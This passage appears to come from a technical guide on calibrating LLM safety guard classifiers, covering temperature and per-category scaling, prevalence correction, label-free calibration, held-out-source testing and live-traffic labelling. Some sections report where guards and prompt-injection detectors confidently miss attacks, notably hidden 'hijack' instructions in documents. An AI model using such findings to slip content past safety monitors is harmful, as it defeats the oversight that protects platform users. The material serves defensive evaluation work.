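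When the groups differ in size or confidence, the best single temperature may not be 1, and applying it can worsen calibration. This is why a single temperature raised Laya's ECE in Khan and Misri's test. Questions with twelve options needed a temperature of 4.20 and those with three to five needed 0.75, so the best single value, 2.43, fit neither group. It slightly lowered the log loss for whether the chosen answer was right, from 0.694 to 0.660, but raised the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, found a milder version of this problem in Chinese-language decision models covering four domains. The fitted temperatures were only 1.02 to 1.11, and a single temperature lowered the pooled ECE but raised the ECE in some domains.

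Separate temperatures leave each item's label unchanged in a two-class guard, but they can change how items from different categories rank against each other, which can be useful. Khan and Misri sorted Laya's answers by confidence and computed the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. Separate temperatures lowered it from 0.182 to 0.137, mainly because fewer overconfident twelve-option answers ranked near the top.

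Separate thresholds can have much the same effect. Khan and Misri looked for thresholds at which 10% of Laya's automatic answers would be wrong.

| Method | Share answered automatically | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidences, one cut-off | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Separate temperatures, one cut-off | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Original confidences, separate cut-offs | 45.4% | 10.3% |

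Nearly all of the gain came from treating the question types separately. A team that only needs to block or escalate could therefore set one threshold per language and skip the temperatures. Separate temperatures are worth the extra step if several programs use the probabilities or if costs change often, because the team can then apply one new cost-based threshold to every language.

The categories must be known before the guard classifies an item. Language, data source and whether the text is a prompt or a response meet this requirement. Harm categories often do not, because many guards assign one only after flagging an item. Categories can also be too broad. Rastogi notes that a temperature for each question type cannot help if the model is miscalibrated in opposite directions on two data sources of the same type.

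### Scores that rounding has made equal

Every correction so far takes the guard's score as its input, so none can separate two items with the same score. The rounding described in the section on fitting creates such ties. In a 16-bit format, log-odds of 8 and 14 both become a probability of exactly 1, although applying T = 4 to the original log-odds would give 0.88 and 0.97. Storing probabilities to four decimal places also rounds them to 1 for all log-odds above about 9.9.

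Software that saves probabilities instead of logits should save P(safe) as well as P(unsafe). Floating-point formats represent small numbers much more finely than numbers just below 1, so the two P(safe) values in this example, 0.0003 and 0.0000008, stay distinct even at 16 bits. This works only if the software computes P(safe) directly from the logits rather than by subtracting a rounded P(unsafe) from 1.

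Besides rounding, reasoning before the verdict can also saturate scores, as it probably did in Na's comparison guard. The unrounded logits of such a guard might still differ between items, but the differences could be meaningless. In that case the fitted temperature will be very large, because giving every item similar odds is the best remaining option. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports several fits on social-science tasks that reached the top of the temperature grid for this reason. The flattened probabilities can have a low ECE but are of little use for choosing which items to block or review.

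### Choosing a richer correction

When a single temperature is not enough, the choice of correction depends on the kind of error and the number of labels.

| Correction | Error it can fix | Labels at 0.5 | Ranking by P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Overconfidence or underconfidence shared by all items | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Platt scaling | The same, plus a constant bias towards one label | Can change | Unchanged if the slope is positive |
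| One temperature per category | Overconfidence or underconfidence that differs between categories | Unchanged | Can change between categories |
| Isotonic regression | Any error that depends only on the score, if risk never falls as the score rises | Can change | Never reverses, but many items become tied |

Isotonic regression cannot fix errors that differ between categories unless the developer fits it to each category separately.

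Flexible corrections need more labels and overfit more. Khan and Misri fitted four methods to each of Laya's question types and averaged the ECE over the types. One of them, histogram binning, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The average ECE was 0.143 before correction, and the first column shows how many labels per type each method needed to reduce it by at least 35%.

| Method | Labels per type | ECE on the fitted items | ECE on held-out items, one split | ECE on held-out items, average of ten splits |
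|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling gave almost the same ECE on fitted and held-out items, so it hardly overfitted. Histogram binning looked best on one split, but Platt scaling was clearly best over ten splits, so a single split is a poor basis for choosing a method. Khan and Misri fitted the last three methods to confidence, whereas a guard developer should fit them to P(unsafe).

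Isotonic regression overfits by producing false certainty. If every calibration item in a range of scores is safe, it gives that range a probability of exactly zero. On Laya's smallest question type, with 25 items, every output was exactly 0 or 1. Khan and Misri suggest limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98, but the platform that allows items only below 0.005 would then never allow anything. To show with 95% confidence that a group's risk is below 0.005, a developer needs about 600 labelled items from that group, all of them safe.

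Separate temperatures overfit when a category has too few mistakes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) fitted one temperature for each question type. ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.033 on multiple-choice questions but rose from 0.012 to 0.030 on yes/no questions, which the model answered almost perfectly. Much of this overfitting can be prevented by fitting a separate temperature only when the shared value of b = 1/T is more than one standard error from the category's true value. Fitting a separate temperature raises the category's expected NLL by about 1/(2n), where n is its number of labelled items, while using the shared temperature raises it in proportion to the squared error in b. These increases are equal when the error in b is one standard error. With 200 items at a confidence of 0.9 and a shared T of 1, a separate temperature is worth fitting only if the category's true T is above about 1.12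 or below about 0.90.

A developer can also use held-out data to choose how many temperatures to fit. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes a Turkish decision model, compares no temperature, one temperature, one per question type, and one for each combination of type and number of options. Its developers fitted all four versions on one part of the data and compared their cross-entropy on another, choosing a simpler version if it came within 0.001 of the best. They chose a single temperature of 1.26. The same procedure works for Platt scaling and isotonic regression, provided the developer reports the final result on a third set of data.

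## Whether a calibration result holds on new traffic

A calibration test describes the data used in it. Live traffic can differ from that data in three ways:

- **Prevalence** changes when unsafe items become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same.
- **Content** changes when the guard meets new attacks, a new language or the output of a different chatbot.
- **Policy** changes when the platform redefines "unsafe", so that the same text gets a different label.

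A formula can correct for the first. The other two need new labels, and sometimes a new guard.

### The correction for prevalence

Suppose a guard is calibrated on data in which a share π of items is unsafe, and a platform uses it on traffic in which the share is π′. Bayes' rule splits the odds that a text x is unsafe into two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{unsafe})}{p(x\mid \text{safe})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

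The first factor is the evidence in the text. It stays the same if unsafe items still look like the old unsafe items and safe items like the old safe ones. Only the second factor changes, so the corrected log-odds are

$$z' = z + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last term is zero for a guard calibrated on balanced data. If 1% of live traffic is unsafe, the correction subtracts ln 99, or 4.60, from every logit. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of ln 99, so the correction lowers it to 0.5.

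| Score on balanced data | 10% of traffic unsafe | 5% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The guard in this table is not defective. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs this correction when prevalence changes. The correction can also raise scores. In Roitman's example, prevalence rises from 20% to 35%, so the correction adds 0.77 to every logit and turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.68.

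The prevalence correction does not repair overconfidence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that it does not change the size of an error in the log-odds. A developer should therefore apply the temperature first and the prevalence shift second. If the right temperature on balanced data is 2, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 after scaling and 0.09 after the shift to 1% prevalence. In the reverse order, the shift would reduce the log-odds to zero, and dividing by 2 would leave the probability at 0.5. *Narrow Decision Models* uses the correct order for its "none of these" answer, shifting the log-odds to the production rate after temperature scaling.

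A platform that only blocks or allows content can move its threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the corrected probability is 1/11. At 1% prevalence, that is equivalent to a threshold of 0.908 on the uncorrected score, which was calibrated on balanced data.

Correcting for prevalence can make a system more accurate but less useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) used a dataset of user requests to study systems that answer only when confident enough. When 30% of the requests were outside the system's scope, the uncorrected policy's precision fell to 0.753. An exact correction restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

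### When the prevalence formula fails

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each class changes while the distribution of items within each class stays the same (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*). Safety benchmarks often break this assumption because their builders choose harmless items that resemble harmful ones, whereas most live traffic is much easier to classify.

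For example, suppose a guard gives a score of 0.99 to 99% of unsafe benchmark items and 1% of safe ones, and 0.01 to the rest. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives a flagged item a 50% probability of being unsafe. But if ordinary safe traffic is easier and only 0.1% of it gets the high score, 91% of flagged items will be unsafe, so the formula's estimate is too low. The opposite error is likely during an attack campaign, when unsafe items become more common because attackers have found a new kind.

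The live prevalence is often unknown. Alexandari and colleagues describe an older method, expectation–maximisation (EM), that estimates it from unlabelled traffic. EM starts with a guess for π′, corrects every score with the formula, takes the average corrected probability as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. It assumes that the original scores are already calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) likewise says that overconfident classifiers need calibration first.

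Small errors matter a great deal when unsafe items are rare. In the example above, suppose true prevalence is 1% but the live false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 1%. The guard then flags 2.97% of traffic. EM counts the extra flags as unsafe items, so it estimates a prevalence of 2%, twice the true value.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested EM on Jev, the commercial decision model mentioned earlier, using five public datasets resampled to simulate changes in prevalence. Jev has no known training prevalence for these tasks, so they used its average prediction on unlabelled development data as π. EM lowered Jev's ECE by 0.027 on financial sentiment and 0.018 on hate speech, the two datasets on which it was worst calibrated before any shift. Most of the error on hate speech remained, since ECE there was 0.279 before the shift.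 Recalibration with labels reduced the error much more. In these tests, the existing calibration error mattered more than the change in prevalence, although the simulated changes were milder than a move from a balanced benchmark to traffic that is 1% unsafe.

### One temperature across many benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on twelve public benchmarks. These models are no longer current, but the study is still useful because they fitted a temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others.

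Calibration varied widely between datasets even before scaling. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. Average ECE across the six guards that can classify prompts rose from 37% on plain harmful requests from HarmBench to 51% on HarmBench prompts that included jailbreak attacks. Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 8.8% to 46.2%.

The guards were better calibrated when they judged the chatbot's responses to the same attacks. Their ECE averaged 20%, about the same as on ordinary response benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes the prompt more than the response.

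Calibration on responses did depend on which chatbot wrote them. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from another model, Solar. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so the exact figures are noisy. Still, a platform that replaces its chatbot should test its guard again, even if the guard has not changed.

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The table shows average ECE, as a percentage, on four response datasets. The last two columns show results for methods, described below, that need no labels.

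| Guard | Original | Temperature from XSTest | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| HarmBench Llama | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
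| HarmBench Mistral | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

The temperature fitted on other data slightly improved calibration for eight guards and worsened it for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine. Liu and colleagues list MD-Judge among the guards that do not tend to be overconfident, so moving its probabilities toward 0.5 probably made it underconfident.

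For prompts, the published averages also improve slightly, but they include XSTest, the dataset used to fit the temperatures. Across the six guards and the other six prompt datasets, the average ECE was 22.0% before scaling and 22.1% after, so the temperatures fitted on XSTest had no overall benefit on those datasets.

Liu and colleagues got better calibration by fitting new temperatures for the three Llama Guard models on just 100 items from the training part of WildGuardMix. On WildGuardMix test prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE was 20.5% originally, 20.4% with the XSTest temperature and 16.4% with the new one. On responses, the figures were 11.1%, 13.0% and 8.6%. The other two Llama Guard models were also best calibrated with their new temperatures.

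Much of the remaining error on prompts probably came from a bias towards "safe". Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix and flagged only 4.4% of the safe ones. An offset can correct that kind of imbalance, unlike a temperature.

### Calibration without labels

Contextual and batch calibration both estimate an offset without labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats its answer as bias. If the log-odds for the blank input are $z_0$, the corrected log-odds are

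$$z' = z - z_0$$

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased guard would give a blank input a probability of 0.5, but a blank prompt is safe, and a guard should confidently say so. WildGuard gave a prompt containing only a space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration therefore added 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt, which turns a P(unsafe) of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where 31% are.

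Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, and it lowered average ECE for five of the six guards. But WildGuard's average rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, which made the mean over all six slightly worse than with no correction. On responses, contextual calibration raised ECE for seven of the nine guards.

Batch calibration uses the guard's average prediction on a batch of unlabelled items instead. If $\bar p$ is the average P(unsafe), then

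$$z' = z - \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

Batch calibration pushes the average P(unsafe) towards 0.5, whatever the true share of unsafe items, so it fails on datasets that are far from balanced. On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. On ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are unsafe, it raised Aegis Guard Permissive's ECE from 8.2% to 27.9%. On live traffic, it could undo a correct prevalence adjustment. If a guard's average P(unsafe) is 0.02, batch calibration changes a score of 0.02 to 0.5, and the guard starts flagging a large share of harmless traffic.

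### Prompt injection with a mismatched calibration set

Lan and colleagues ran a more recent test of transfer in October 2026, on the 47,611 prompt-injection examples described earlier. They compared Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detectors, Jev, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.5, which they prompted to state the probability of an attack. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, says it trains the model to give calibrated probabilities. The last row of the table is calculated by predicting the same probability for every example, equal to the share of attacks in the test set.

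| Source of the probability | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, raw | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.06 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, scaled | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.10 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, raw | 0.801 | 0.794 | 4.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, scaled | 0.607 | 0.495 | 1.26 |
| Jev, as supplied | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.5 judge, raw | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 judge, scaled | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.55 |
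| Constant 0.88 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.36 |

Temperature scaling greatly reduced the larger Prompt Guard's NLL, but its ECE was still 0.571. Predicting 0.5 for every prompt would give an NLL of 0.69. None of the systems did as well as predicting 0.88 for every prompt, although that value has the advantage of being based on the test set's prevalence.

Lan and colleagues fitted Prompt Guard's temperature on 2,000 separate examples, but that temperature did not suit the test set. At the 0.5 threshold, the detector was wrong on 83% of the test prompts, mostly because it missed attacks, so the best temperature for those prompts was probably close to infinite.

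For the GPT-5.5 judge, scaling improved NLL but worsened ECE, probably because 88% of the test prompts were attacks. Softening the judge's probabilities reduced the NLL penalty for its confident misses, but it also lowered the probabilities of the attacks it had caught. The judge's average probability of an attack was probably already too low, and scaling moved it further from 0.88.

Lan and colleagues warn that a mixture with 88% attacks does not represent natural traffic, and they advise against applying its calibration figures to a deployment. They also adapted the systems unequally, fitting a temperature for Prompt Guard on the target task but using Jev's probabilities as supplied, with one fixed wording of the question. The comparison therefore shows that Jev's training did not guarantee calibration on this task, but it does not show that Jev would be worse than Prompt Guard after similar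 adaptation. Jev missed 64.9% of attacks and flagged only 4.8% of harmless prompts, so an offset might help it more than a temperature.

The labels may also explain some of the error. About 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents. *Confidently Wrong* notes that many BIPIA instructions are harmless requests, such as to recommend a book, and excludes them because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. Lan and colleagues do not describe a similar filter.

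### Confident misses behind a low ECE

When unsafe items are rare, a guard can miss most of them and still have a low ECE. If 1% of items are unsafe, a guard that gives every item a probability of zero has an ECE of 0.01.

*Confidently Wrong* tested Prompt Guard 2 86M on 838 documents, 60 of which contained hidden scams or misinformation. The detector's ECE was 0.062, which looks acceptable but is only slightly better than the 0.072 a detector would get by giving every document a probability of zero. The average probability on the 60 attacks was only about 0.09, which gave an "attack-conditional" ECE of 0.907. An ECE computed on one class does not measure calibration, but this one does show that the detector gave real attacks very low scores.

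The study set each detector's threshold on harmless standalone prompts and kept it fixed for every kind of attack. Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 1% of jailbreaks but 69% of "hijack" injections, which are hidden instructions that change the model's task without containing anything harmful. The attacks it missed scored near zero on average, but any missed attack would have scored low because the thresholds for the three detectors tested were between 0.004 and 0.028.

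A failure like this can come from poor ranking or from poor calibration. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on hijack injections, so it ranked them slightly worse than chance. When the study chose a new threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on harmless documents of the same kind, the detector missed 99% of the attacks. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, missed 80% at its old threshold, but with an AUROC of 0.91 its scores still separated attacks from harmless documents, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks.

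Betthauser and colleagues tested their model, Lev-3B, on a source of computer logs that they had excluded from training, calibration and model selection. Lev-3B looks for rare anomalies in logs, a task similar to a guard model's. Its ECE on the 115,013 sessions from this source was only 0.021, yet it gave 2,105 anomalous sessions an anomaly probability of 0.1 or less. It gave only 84 normal sessions a probability of 0.9 or more. The published scores imply that about 2.9% of the sessions, or roughly 3,400, were anomalous, so the model confidently missed more than 60% of the anomalies.

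The temperature fitted on familiar logs lowered NLL from 0.205 to 0.124 and removed all but one of the confident false alarms, but it left 1,912 of the confident misses. A developer who looked only at NLL and ECE would have concluded that the classifier was well calibrated on the new source.

### Temperatures fitted in another domain

In *Narrow Decision Models*, the temperature for yes/no questions raised their ECE from 0.012 to 0.030 even on similar synthetic data. The multiple-choice temperature improved calibration on the synthetic test questions, reducing average confidence from 0.865 to 0.698, close to the accuracy of 0.678. But on a public dataset of user requests with four possible answers, where the model was right 95.6% of the time, the same temperature made its confidence far too low and raised NLL from 0.123 to 0.232.

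Studies outside language models have found the same problem. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they barely improved ECE and made the models more confident in their mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and applied it to images with heavy cloud, where ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

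A confidence threshold can fail on data from a new source even when the classifier's accuracy there is good. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two language models classified network traffic from an unfamiliar dataset with 77% to 78% accuracy. The study had set a confidence threshold that the correct label should pass 90% of the time, but on the new dataset the correct label never passed it.

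### Changes in policy

A new policy can make old calibration labels wrong. Suppose a guard scores 1,000 items at 0.9 and 900 are unsafe. The platform then allows one topic, which accounts for 300 of the 1,000 items. If 90% of the items on every topic were unsafe under the old policy, 630 of the 1,000 are unsafe under the new one. Changing 0.9 to 0.63 would restore calibration on average, but the correct probability would be 0 for the newly allowed topic and still 0.9 for the rest. No function of the score can separate the two groups, because all the items have the same score.

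The developer therefore has to retrain the guard, change its instructions or add a rule for the topic. Annotators then need to relabel the affected calibration items under the new policy before anyone fits a temperature.

Public benchmarks have the same problem because each has its own policy. The datasets Liu and colleagues used have between 8 and 19 unsafe categories, and some count copyright violations or profanity. Liu and colleagues reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe" so the results could be compared, but the underlying definitions still differ. Some of the variation in ECE between benchmarks therefore comes from different definitions of "unsafe".

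Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UniGuard*, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents' actions and on policies supplied with each request. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar format. They retrained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a conversation and records of agents' actions. Average ECE on the unfamiliar formats fell by 35 percentage points. Because F1 also rose by 45 points, much of the drop in ECE probably came from more accurate classification rather than better-scaled confidence.

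### Holding out whole sources

A random test split cannot show how well a safety classifier will perform on a new source, because the same sources appear in training and testing. Betthauser and colleagues found the confident misses only because they had kept one logging system out of every earlier step.

A developer with several data sources can repeat this for each one:

1. Remove one source from training, checkpoint selection and calibration.
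2. Train the guard and fit the temperature on the other sources.
3. Measure NLL, P(unsafe) calibration, misses and false alarms on the source left out.
4. Return it, remove the next source and repeat.

If retraining is too expensive, the developer can keep the guard fixed and leave sources out of the temperature fit only. This tests only whether the temperature transfers to new sources, not whether the guard does. The worst result on a held-out source matters as much as the average, because the next source may resemble that one. A source can be a dataset, an attack method, a language or the chatbot that wrote the responses. The most recent month of traffic is also a useful held-out source, because attacks change over time.

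### Labelling live traffic

Many platforms label only the items their guard flags, because reviewers already see those. These labels show how many flags are false alarms, but they give no information about the unsafe items the guard passed. A random sample of all traffic includes both false alarms and missed unsafe items, although it contains few unsafe items when prevalence is low. Labelling extra flagged items in addition to the random sample makes better use of reviewers' time.

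Suppose a guard screens 100,000 items a day and flags 2,000. Reviewers label 500 random flagged items and 1,500 random passed ones.

| Group | Items | Labelled | Unsafe among labelled | Estimated unsafe in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Passed | 98,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 196 |

The estimated prevalence is 1.4%, and the guard catches about 86% of unsafe items. Pooling the labels without weights would give a prevalence of 15%, because flagged items make up a quarter of the labels but only 2% of traffic. Each labelled item therefore needs a weight equal to the number of items it represents, which is 4 for a flagged item and about 65 for a passed one. The same weights apply when computing NLL and ECE and when fitting a temperature or offset.

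The estimated number of misses is based on only three items, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 40 to 570. Labeling more passed items, especially those with scores just below the threshold, would narrow the interval, as long as the weights reflect the new sampling rates. Items with scores near zero still need some labels, because that is where confident misses occur.

### When to refit

The developer should recheck calibration whenever there is a new guard checkpoint, prompt template, numerical format, chatbot, language or product, or any change in policy. Between these events, the developer can take a random sample each month and compare the sum of P(unsafe) over the sample with the number of unsafe items in it. If the probabilities for 5,000 items add up to 70 and the guard is calibrated, the sample should contain about 70 unsafe items, with a standard deviation of at most 8.4. Finding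 110 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

Statistics that need no labels can give an earlier warning. Useful ones include the share of items flagged, the average P(unsafe) and the share of scores in each range. In the network-traffic study, the collapse in confidence would have been obvious without any labels. But these statistics cannot show whether a rise in flags comes from more unsafe items or more false alarms, and a new attack that scores near zero barely changes them.

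Measuring how different the new texts look cannot replace labelling them. In *Confidently Wrong*, a classifier could tell each new set of attacks from the original set almost perfectly, even the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well. Monitoring that uses outcomes can also be slow to detect a change. *Available Guardrails* simulated a change in the correct answers while the inputs stayed the same, and 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. Labelling should therefore continue when a monitor raises no alarm and increase when it does.

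The new labels then determine the response:

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence has changed, but miss and false-alarm rates have not | Prevalence | Shift the log-odds or move the threshold |
| Ranking is still good, but probabilities are too extreme or biased | Content | Refit the temperature, or use Platt scaling |
| Ranking is poor for one source or attack type | Content the guard does not recognise | Retrain the guard, or send that traffic to another check |
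| Errors are concentrated in topics with new rules | Policy | Change the guard or its instructions, relabel and refit |

A refit often has to rely on few labels. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore combines the new temperature with the old one on a logarithmic scale, giving the new one less weight when its bootstrap interval is wide. For example, if the old temperature is 2.0 and the new one is 1.4 with 80% of the weight, the combined temperature is 1.5. When the new estimate is very uncertain, the method uses it only if it would lower the model's confidence, so a small sample with unusually few mistakes cannot make the model more confident.
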